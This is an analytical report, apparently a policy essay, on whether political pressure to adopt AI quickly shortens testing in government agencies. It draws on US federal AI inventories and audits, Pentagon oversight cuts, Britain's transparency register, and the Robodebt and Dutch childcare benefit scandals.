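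Better tests shorten testing only when kH/b is above about 2.7, which means the agency was already testing fairly seriously. With better tools, the most pressured agency in the table tests slightly longer, 1.8 months instead of 1.35, and the harm still falls by half. The model also leaves out the time and money needed to build the extra capacity. In practice an agency may need a year to hire a good team, and an official whose launch is due in six months has little reason to start hiring.

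### Ding's long race

The cost of delay, b, is supposed to be partly national. If a country's power depends on adopting AI first, every month of testing weakens the country as well as slowing service. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) notes that Jeffrey Ding's book on how technologies spread has drawn attention from Microsoft and the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak. But Ding's recommendations are very different from a 30-day deadline.

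Ding (2024), in *The Innovation Fallacy*, argues that economic leadership comes from spreading ordinary skills widely. In the first industrial revolution, Britain's rivals had better higher technical education, but Britain's mechanics' institutes taught applied mechanics to many more people. In the second, the United States had land-grant colleges, technical institutes and standard screw threads. Its machines weren't the most sophisticated, but by 1907 its factories had more than twice as much machine horsepower per worker as those of Britain or Germany. For AI, he recommends supporting community colleges and centres that help small firms test and adopt new tools.

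In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding proposes that the United States prepare for a "diffusion marathon" rather than a sprint to AGI. In the South China Morning Post interview *China vs. USA* (2026), he says that the marathon lasts decades and has "no obvious finish line". He points out that electricity did not raise American productivity until four decades after the first dynamo.

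On that timescale, three more months of testing is about 1% of 25 years, so the national part of b is tiny, although the claimant waiting for a decision still loses three months. The delays would add up if thousands of systems had to queue for one small team of testers, which is another reason to build testing capacity. Ding (2023) doesn't see safeguards as a handicap, and in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* told a Senate committee that claims that US regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water".

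There are reasons not to rely too heavily on Ding's argument. AI may spread much faster than electricity did. Torreggiani and colleagues cite a Microsoft estimate that 17.8% of the world's working-age population already uses it, though using a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganizing an office's work around one. Ding's forecasts have a mixed record too. In the same testimony, sixteen months before DeepSeek released R1, he said Chinese language models were years behind. He told the senators that his argument applies less to military power, so it is a weak reply to the Pentagon. His argument would also matter less if, as Forethought argues, slow adoption now leads to a worse rush later.

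Analysts disagree about whether the US or China is behind in adopting AI. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) puts China perhaps years ahead in deployment, but argues that public trust and safety, not speed, will decide the outcome. In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa discusses why China may not be as far ahead in adoption as many assume. An official who shortens a test to catch up may therefore be responding to a gap that nobody has measured well.

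### When a system is hard to remove

The testing model treats a launch as final, which makes early mistakes look serious. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the classic reason for thinking that they often are. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. In an agency, the clerks who knew the manual process retire, other software comes to rely on the new system's outputs, and the manager who championed it has a reputation to protect.

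Being able to stop a faulty system quickly can replace a good deal of testing. Suppose a faulty system does 5 points of harm a month, and the agency needs 20 months to notice the fault and withdraw the system. That gives H = 100, as before, and a best testing time of 7.7 months. If the agency could notice and withdraw within four months, H would be 20, and it could launch after 2.3 months with no more expected harm than in the first case. But the agency must actually be able to act that quickly, and at the VA the missing evidence lists continued for years after the first internal warning.

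Economists disagree about what this implies for the pace of adoption. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. In the published version, faster improvement can justify slower adoption if the technology's potential harms are large and grow with its productivity. Firms that don't bear all the harm they cause choose the wrong pace, much like the agency that counts only 30%.

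Gans (2025) argues in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that the best rate of adoption depends on how regulators learn about harms. If regulators can discover harms only by watching the technology in real use, they learn nothing by waiting, and faster adoption reveals the harms sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger when adoption can be reversed.

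Both positions fit into the testing model. Gans describes a world where tests before launch find very little. If k were only 0.03, the formula would give no testing, because each month's delay would lose at least as many points as the testing saved. But an immediate full launch would expose everyone to the full 100 points of harm. A small launch, with close monitoring and a way to reverse it, exposes far fewer people and finds faults that laboratory tests missed. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, proposes a similar approach, with small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. His argument supports starting early on a small scale, but it gives little support to ordering a whole department to deploy by a fixed date, because that would remove the reversibility his case depends on.

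### What would refute the race explanation

According to the race explanation, agencies test less because leaders reward early launches. If agencies test just as little where nobody rewards an early launch, the explanation is wrong, even if their testing is poor.

The most direct way to check whether an order to speed up shortens testing would be to compare testing times for similar systems before and after the order, in an agency that received it and in one that did not. If the two agencies' testing times moved together, the order made no difference. If a single agency tests its ordinary payroll software as lightly as its AI, the likely cause is habit or a shortage of testers. Extending a deadline would also help identify the cause, because an agency that finds no more faults with three extra months probably lacked skill rather than time.

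Salahuddin and colleagues offer a rival explanation that does not depend on a race. They call it "speed asymmetry", meaning that an employee can take up a new AI tool in minutes, while the rules to govern it take months or years to write. They point to Britain in 2023, when the Cabinet Office warned civil servants not to put sensitive data into generative AI tools that many were already using, which they could do without any minister demanding speed. Their paper is a conceptual analysis that they have yet to test with interviews or case studies. If they are right, the gap between use and rules should be about as wide in governments that never speak of a race as in those that do. If the race explanation is right, the gap should be widest where budgets and careers depend on early adoption, and government files should contain waivers and shortened test plans that give speed as the reason.

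The outcome of a single fast launch neither confirms nor refutes the race explanation. An agency whose hasty launch failed may have been hurrying to save money or clear a backlog, and even then a race may also have contributed. In the worked example, an agency that counts only 30% of the harm stops testing at 3.7 months even without a race. Adding a political reward for speed cuts that to 1.35 months and doubles the remaining harm.

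## What inventories and audits show about oversight

If pressure to adopt AI shortens testing, agencies' own records should show it. The United States has the fullest public records. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires most federal agencies to publish a list of their AI uses every year and document their checks on the riskiest ones. The current rules are in OMB's memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. As its title suggests, the memo is mainly meant to get agencies to use more AI, and it directs them to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" as well as to run tests.

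### How M-25-21 works

An agency first decides whether a use of AI is *high-impact*, meaning that the AI's output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights, their access to things like housing, credit or government services, or their health and safety. The definition also covers effects on critical infrastructure and sensitive government assets. A system can be high-impact even if an official approves each decision. OMB lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including deciding benefit claims, detecting fraud, diagnosing patients, identifying suspects and screening job applicants. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain this in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

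OMB's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The memo would therefore not cover the fixed rules behind the VA's flawed survivor letters, although it could cover a component that used machine learning to read the scanned documents. The memo also does not cover national security systems.

For each high-impact use, the agency must:

1. test the system before deployment (if the vendor won't share the code or model, the agency can query the system and inspect the outputs, or give the vendor test data and get the results);
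2. write an impact assessment, which a colleague who did not help develop the system must review, and which the official accepting the risk must sign;
3. monitor the system for faults and harmful effects once it is in use;
4. train the staff who operate it;
5. provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
6. offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
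7. let users and the public give feedback.

None of these practices has a defined passing threshold. An agency must test a system that looks for benefit fraud, but OMB does not say how many false accusations are too many, so in effect the official who signs the assessment decides.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the seven practices. They had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply.

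An agency can lawfully keep a system running without all seven practices if it determines that the system is not high-impact. It can also run the system as a pilot, as long as the trial is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report new ones to OMB within 30 days. But OMB wants the same officer to "champion" the agency's AI goals, so the person who can waive a check is also responsible for promoting adoption.

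Much of this dates from the Biden administration, whose 2024 memo already required minimum practices for AI that affected rights or safety. According to Just Security, agencies had to stop using any system they could not bring into compliance, starting in December 2024. M-25-21 replaced that memo and gave agencies about 16 more months to comply. It also covers less AI. As Brookings points out, the 2024 rules applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the new ones apply only to AI that is a principal basis for it. A tool that sorts tips for a detective may well influence whom she investigates without being a principal basis for any arrest.

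### Thousands of systems and many blank fields

Brookings found that 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in their 2025 inventories, 69% more than in 2024 and five times the 2023 total. Clearer reporting instructions probably account for some of the growth, and the inventories leave out any AI that DOGE deployed. Agencies marked 445 uses (12.3%) as high-impact, compared with 351 (16.5%) in 2024, when the definition was broader.

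In the study, more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards. But agencies posted most of these inventories in early 2026, before the April deadline, so a blank field did not yet break the stop rule. An entry missing one answer also counts the same as one missing them all. A blank can mean that nobody ran the test, that the test was still under way, or that somebody ran it but didn't record it, and the difference matters to people whose claims depend on the system.

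Some entries are less ambiguous. In January 2026, FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was already using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs, while still working on its impact assessment. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reported that the FBI, which had nine high-impact uses, including facial recognition, had not completed the required assessments of bias, safety and performance either. Both agencies' own entries showed that they had put a system into use before finishing a check, which is the third step of the claim.

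An agency can also reduce its number of unfinished checks by classifying fewer systems as high-impact. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept their status and 32 lost it. Another eight gained it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the downgraded systems include some that use machine learning to triage threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency relied on new wording, reasoning that the output was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

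Agencies' decisions about new systems probably matter more. The federal data, as republished in *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), contain another 110 systems that fell into categories OMB presumes to be high-impact but that agencies determined were not. That is about one in five of the systems that might have counted as high-impact. At the Department of Homeland Security it was nearly half, since MeriTalk reports 51 high-impact uses there and 46 that the department ruled out. Many of these decisions may be correct. For example, a search tool that helps an officer find a file is rarely the principal basis for a decision.

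Agencies seem to differ in how strictly they read the definition of high-impact AI. According to FedScoop, high-impact uses made up 59% of the VA's inventory and 23% of Homeland Security's, while NASA reported one out of 425 and the Commerce Department left the category out. Some of this variation is to be expected, since NASA makes few decisions about people's benefits. But a Brookings researcher told FedScoop she was surprised by how few the Department of Health and Human Services reported, given how many medical uses OMB presumes to be high-impact.

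The government's personnel office has since offered all agencies a narrower reading of the stricter category. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the office thinks AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside it. OMB's own list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening and hiring. The two positions are compatible if a person really makes the decision and the AI only helps, but that depends on how closely the person checks its output.

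Agencies kept poor records before the current push for speed. In a December 2023 audit that made 35 recommendations, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, told 15 agencies to correct their inventories. Two months later, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that Homeland Security did not verify whether it had described each of its AI uses correctly. The inventories can't show whether the pressure to adopt AI has made the gaps worse, because neither their questions nor their definition stayed the same across the two periods. But even if agencies are no more careless than before, their carelessness now affects far more systems.

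### What agencies did when the deadline came

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the April 2026 deadline. Some had complied, some had changed their labels, and several had published nothing.

| Agency | What it did | What remained unfinished in April |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Paused or ended uses that fell short; lists one high-impact use | Nothing, according to the department |
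| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine safeguard fields for each of 90 deployed uses; retired or pulled back four others | Nothing, according to the department |
| NASA | Reported proper safeguards for its one high-impact use | Monitoring procedures and the independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use | Information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact | Some requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
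| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses | No deployed high-impact uses left to report on |

Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had posted no update when FedScoop published its findings.

The stop rule had some effect. Labor and the VA both took systems out of use or pulled them back, which they might not have done without a date and a penalty. The VA's update also shows why blank fields are weak evidence of missing safeguards. Its new inventory had sections on safeguards that the old one lacked, and the VA filled them in for all 90 systems. We can't tell from the inventory whether the VA had done many of the checks before anyone asked for the details or completed a lot of forms in a hurry. At NASA, by contrast, a spokesperson said that the proper guardrails were in place while the agency's own entry listed an unfinished review.

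Energy's relabelling has a plausible explanation. The two systems were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, and an assistant that drafts emails seems unlikely to be the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But staff could use the same assistant to summarise evidence for a disciplinary case, and the label describes only the use the agency intends.

Agencies rarely requested waivers. FedScoop found only one, for a Los Alamos National Laboratory document search tool that the Department of Energy does not class as high-impact. Relabelling may be more convenient, because a waiver must be renewed every year while a relabelled system is no longer subject to the stricter rules.

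Homeland Security posted its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had filled in most of the safeguard sections for its high-impact uses. But Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without explanation and erased its safeguard information. ICE moved a licence plate reader, listed as operational since September 2025, back to "pilot", which exempts it from the minimum practices. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard fields, all of which had been marked "in progress".

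The update also disclosed that ICE had been using a translation tool since June 2025, although the previous inventory listed it as not yet deployed. Officers use the tool in immigration interviews, where a mistranslated answer could damage someone's case. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, praised the new entry as a good disclosure but noted that the tool had run for a year before the public could know about it. Counting blank fields would not reveal this gap, because the previous entry described the tool as a future system.

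ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One screened job applicants' CVs, and the other, Hurricane Score, had since 2019 rated how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending. It is unclear whether the stop rule led to either decision. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded in October that the department and ICE had still failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards.

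Agencies that report no high-impact uses are harder to assess from the outside. The Small Business Administration reported none in April. By September, its inspector general had concluded that the agency needed better classifications for high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general also called for an AI governance board, which M-25-21 had required major agencies to set up by July 2025.

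### Who is left to check

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which has to report on deployment speed, also runs Responsible AI, the department's programme for making its AI systems safe and trustworthy. The division in charge of the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to a GAO review published that October (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Officials told the auditors that the division was unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring (EconoTimes, 2026, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*). In April, 29 of the programme's 64 planned pieces of work were unfinished.

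GAO's review, *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the department also moved the whole office down the hierarchy in August 2025, so its head now reports to the research chief instead of directly to the deputy secretary. The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. It has started meeting again but still has no charter that sets how often it meets.

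The auditors also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. According to EconoTimes, seven said they would monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, and three did not know. Four had not identified any operational risks. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) also reports from the survey that the Marine Corps could not use the Responsible AI tools on classified networks, and that the Air Force complained vendors revealed too little about their models.

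Ten systems can't represent the 378 that the department had counted by February. The seven vacancies don't mean that nobody tested those systems, since the division writes guidance and the individual services are supposed to apply it. The council stopped meeting more than a year before Hegseth signed his memo, and the survey ended in August 2025, so the memo can't have caused either problem. It asked a department whose oversight was already thin to move much faster.

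In May 2025 Hegseth himself ordered cuts to another group of checkers, the office that oversees operational testing of weapons. He told it to shed staff and drop any function that was redundant or that the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that this reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. The remaining staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, unfamiliar kinds of programmes, or both. They saw a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

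The order removed more than half of the office, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing had risen again to 45 posts by September 2025, still well below the earlier level. Hegseth said he aimed to make the force more lethal, ready and efficient and to save $300 million a year. The office covers weapons of every kind, and the cuts came more than seven months before the AI memo, so they are poor evidence of an AI race. But the department now has fewer independent people to judge whether a weapon that relies on AI works.

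### Buying faster than testing

The most direct evidence that haste weakened checks comes from contracts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 AI purchases at four agencies and draws on interviews with the officials behind them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities draft plans for reducing disaster damage. Its officials told GAO that negotiating a new contract would have made them miss key deadlines, so they used an existing one. Its terms did not let them require the vendor to test the system after the award. FEMA has since retired the system.

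The Pentagon first funded Maven, a project that uses AI to find potential targets in imagery, without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. Officials then found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They are now adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts.

In both cases, officials said they gave up some control over a vendor to save time, which is much stronger evidence than a blank field. But Maven began in 2017, and GAO does not connect FEMA's deadlines to any race. The auditors chose the 13 purchases for variety, so the sample cannot show how common such trade-offs are.

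A shortage of skills came up more often than haste. Officials at all five agencies the auditors interviewed said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. The team behind the VA's Automated Decision Support tool, which gathers evidence for benefit claims, struggled to set good criteria for choosing a vendor. At the federal cybersecurity agency, the shortage delayed purchasing work. A lack of experts can therefore make an agency both slow and careless. Some of the difficulty lies in the technology, because well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet, according to officials at the government's standards institute.

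Some oversight was better. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, was testing the reliability of leading models before awarding multi-year contracts for a shared chatbot service. The VA abandoned a tool for finding signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey responses before putting it into production, because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify the cost. But officials didn't record what they had learned, even though the VA has several other AI projects on suicide prevention. None of the four agencies required staff to record such lessons.

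Senior VA officials told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer innovative. A request to add three months for testing would be unpopular, even though most of the delay would have other causes.

The supply of experts has probably shrunk. Brookings counted 318 federal technical job listings that mentioned AI skills in 2024. Between the start of 2025 and the study's publication in April 2026, it found only 160 listings for full-time roles that explicitly required those skills. Many of the specialists hired in the Biden administration's recruitment drive were still on probation when job cuts began in early 2025. This made them easier to dismiss, but the number who left is unknown.

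At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, a technology manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said that cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rojas would give agents minimal privileges and let them run without a person only where an agency has a very good risk management framework, has analysed its networks and monitors them continuously. He believes his department meets this standard, but earlier in the year its inspector general found that it lacked required AI governance and cybersecurity controls and might not know of all the AI it was using.

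Rojas was speaking for himself, and he seems to have been talking about IT and security work. M-25-21 still requires suitable human oversight for high-impact uses, and an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, wanted to keep humans in the loop. But Rojas's argument is worth taking seriously because agencies often present AI as a way to manage with fewer staff, while he gives the lack of staff as a reason to drop the human check on the AI.

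### Britain's short register

Britain's public records are much less extensive. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly. The standard requires disclosure but has no equivalent of the American stop rule. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises public spending, reported that only 33 records had been published as of that January. The committee also found that about half of the digital and data posts advertised across the civil service in 2024 had gone unfilled, and that ageing computer systems and poor data hindered the effective use of AI.

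A register with 33 records could mean that departments had few such tools or that they had disclosed few of them. The committee thought the number was too low to give the public confidence. Its findings came two months after the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, so they describe the situation at the start of the ministers' push to adopt AI. In 2026 the government wrote to the committee to postpone action on its recommendations.

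In November 2026 a minister told Parliament that the government does not centrally track which AI models departments use. Individual departments may keep good records, but if researchers found a serious fault in a widely used model, ministers would have to ask each department whether it was relying on that model, and for what.

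## Inquiries into Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Inventories and audits can show that an agency skipped a check, but they seldom show why. Inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands revealed more about the reasons. Both governments had automated part of the search for overpaid benefits, and both demanded large sums from people who owed little or nothing.

### How Robodebt created false debts

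Robodebt, which began in July 2015, compared the income that Australian benefit claimants had reported to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, with figures the tax office had from their employers. Benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the employers' figures often covered a whole financial year.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) explains the method in its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). When the figures differed, the department told the person to go online and explain. If the person gave no acceptable explanation, the system used *income averaging*. It spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, treated the result as the person's real income in each fortnight, and calculated a debt from it.

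Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights, then loses their job and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight of the year. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar a claimant earns above A$150 a fortnight.

| Fortnights | Real income | Income after averaging | Benefit wrongly reclaimed |
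|---|---|---|---|
| 1–13, working, no benefit | A$2,000 each | A$1,000 each | None |
| 14–26, out of work, on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 each | A$425 each |

The false debt is A$5,525, and the 10% penalty that the department added to debts brings it to about A$6,078. The person owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer if someone earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also have worked in this example if the employer had reported that the job lasted only 13 fortnights, but employers didn't have to give dates more precise than the financial year. Students were especially exposed to errors because, as the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the Australian tax year and academic year don't coincide.

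The department had compared these figures for years, but had treated a mismatch only as a reason to look at the file. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year and asked employers for details where necessary. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year, with as little staff involvement as possible.

Robodebt depended on moving the burden of proof to claimants. They now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Some claimants had moved and never saw the letter, and the system treated their silence as grounds for averaging their income. The department deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

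The law required the department to use a person's actual fortnightly income, which an average alone did not prove. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

### A savings target with a start date

The pressure to adopt Robodebt came from the budget. The government elected in 2013 had promised to control spending, and Scott Morrison, who became social services minister in December 2014 and later prime minister, said he would be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Ministers often spoke of fraud, though the Royal Commission heard that fraud in the welfare system was minuscule. The package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from income matching.

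In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the benefits law, advised that averaging might not be consistent with that law. A briefing that Morrison signed on 20 February 2015 still stated that the plan would need new legislation, but by 3 March a draft Cabinet proposal stated that it would not. Officials had removed the references to averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. Because they still planned to review all 866,857 mismatches, the commission did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the scheme had fundamentally changed.

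Officials also had evidence that the method miscalculated debts. Their department's own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). In a pilot with 2,600 people in May and June 2015, about 60% did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed, so averaging would be the normal outcome rather than a last resort. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the department's head but never sent it. The commission could not tell whether she had heard the results orally or staff had been afraid to deliver bad news.

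A version of Robodebt run by staff started on 1 July 2015, the date given in the Cabinet proposal. In September 2016 the online system went from a limited release, whose last stage involved about 1,000 people, to 20,000 letters a week. The department had not properly evaluated the pilot or the staff-run version, and it had not tested the online screens with users, which it planned to do in 2017.

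The commission thought the timetable was too compressed for a scheme of this size, but accepted that tight timetables were not unusual in Australian budgets. Haste is only part of the explanation, since other hurried measures presumably did not produce unlawful debts on this scale. Robodebt was different because its savings depended on the unlawful step, income averaging. Without it, staff would have had to establish each person's fortnightly income, which would have eliminated the promised savings.

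### Five years of warnings

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her managers in 2016 and wrote to the department's head in January 2017. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had written to the minister a month earlier. Whiteford also warned about averaging in 2017, but he recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* thinking at the time that officials "can't possibly have done that".

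Several official bodies could have stopped the scheme. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that income averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so other claimants were unlikely to hear of them. The consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers prepared a critical report, but the department never took delivery of it.

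The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked Social Services for its legal advice. The department first withheld the 2014 advice, then provided it with a false claim that the scheme had since changed. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report did not question whether averaging was lawful, and ministers then cited the report as proof that it was. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told Social Services in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it.

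Two claimants took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. That September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. In November, about five years after the first legal warning, the minister announced that the government would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. The scheme closed in June 2020.

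### Compensation and blame in Australia

The Australian government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.751 billion of debts. It had budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion by 2022. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The mothers of two young men affected by Robodebt told the commission about their sons' suicides, and the commission was confident that there had been other such deaths.

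A class action settlement led to payments of about A$112 million in 2022. The claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of A$3,800 each. The lawyers expected fixed payments to begin in October 2026, but people who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

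Holding officials to account took years as well. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reports that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Only four of them still worked in the public service and could be penalised. Their penalties ranged from a reprimand to demotion.

In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that two engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four did not engage in corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, of Human Services, had misled colleagues at Social Services while they prepared the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, of Social Services, had misled the Ombudsman. Neither will face prosecution, because key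 admissions they made to the investigators are inadmissible in a criminal court.

The two inquiries reached different conclusions about Withnell and Morrison. The Royal Commission concluded that Withnell had deliberately set out to mislead Cabinet. In its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission was not satisfied that he had, because colleagues may have persuaded him by late February 2015 that the scheme needed no legislation. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had failed to ask an obvious question and so allowed Cabinet to be misled. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the later inquiry blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that their advice was misleading.

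If Withnell had been persuaded, pressure may have worked partly by making a weak legal argument seem good enough. That would be harder to prevent than lying, because an official who believes a scheme is lawful will sign a form saying so.

### What the Dutch algorithm did

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance, based on a parent's estimated income and childcare hours, and settles the final amount later. In 2013 it began using a risk-classification model to choose which claims to check. The model scored each claim based on patterns in earlier claims that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Officials examined the highest-scoring claims by hand, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that they were not told why a claim had scored highly.

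The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that, from March 2016 to October 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. A foreign parent's right to the benefit depends on living in the country lawfully, but officials could have checked that directly. The regulator ruled that this use of nationality was discriminatory. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for this and other misuse of nationality data. Some of that misuse did not involve the model. For example, when officials suspected a group of Ghanaian claimants of fraud, they requested data on every Ghanaian applicant.

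### What Dutch law and officials did

The model influenced whom officials checked, but a much older rule made the consequences ruinous. Parents had to pay part of their childcare bill themselves, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000 and the benefit covers 90% of it, or €10,800. The parent owes the other €1,200 but has receipts for only €900. A proportionate rule would cover 90% of the €11,700 that the parent can prove and reclaim €270. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent had to repay the full €10,800.

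Officials believed that the 2005 law required this. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, agreed until October 2019, when it decided that the law allowed a proportionate amount. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary instalment plan.

Political pressure grew sharply in 2013, after news broke that gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and claim benefits. Members of parliament demanded a crackdown. According to Amnesty International, the tax authority's extra anti-fraud work also had to bring in enough money to cover its cost, which gave the authority a reason to reclaim as much as it could.

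In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. That August the National Ombudsman also called for compensation, criticising the authority for its harsh treatment of 232 families, most of them customers of one childminding agency. That case had begun with suspicions about the agency rather than a risk score.

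A parliamentary committee publicly questioned ministers and officials in late 2020. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority and ministers. The government resigned in January 2021. That month, public prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

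A second parliamentary inquiry examined Dutch fraud policy as a whole. Its 2024 report, *Blind to People and the Law*, concluded that government, parliament and the courts had all failed to protect people, and warned that a similar scandal could happen again. Parents whom the government recognises as victims receive at least €30,000 and relief from many debts. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents, and many were still waiting for a decision on compensation for further losses. By then, Palmen had become the minister responsible for compensation.

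Even with a neutral risk model, the repayment rule would still have ruined families, though not always the same ones. Under a proportionate rule, a parent whom the model wrongly flagged might have faced a frozen payment and a bill for €270, which is unfair but seldom ruinous. The model therefore helped determine which families were harmed, but the severity of the harm depended largely on the rule and the officials who applied it. The use of nationality makes the model a misaligned deployment in its own right, but accounts that attribute the whole scandal to an algorithm blame it too much.

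### How far the cases bear on AI adoption

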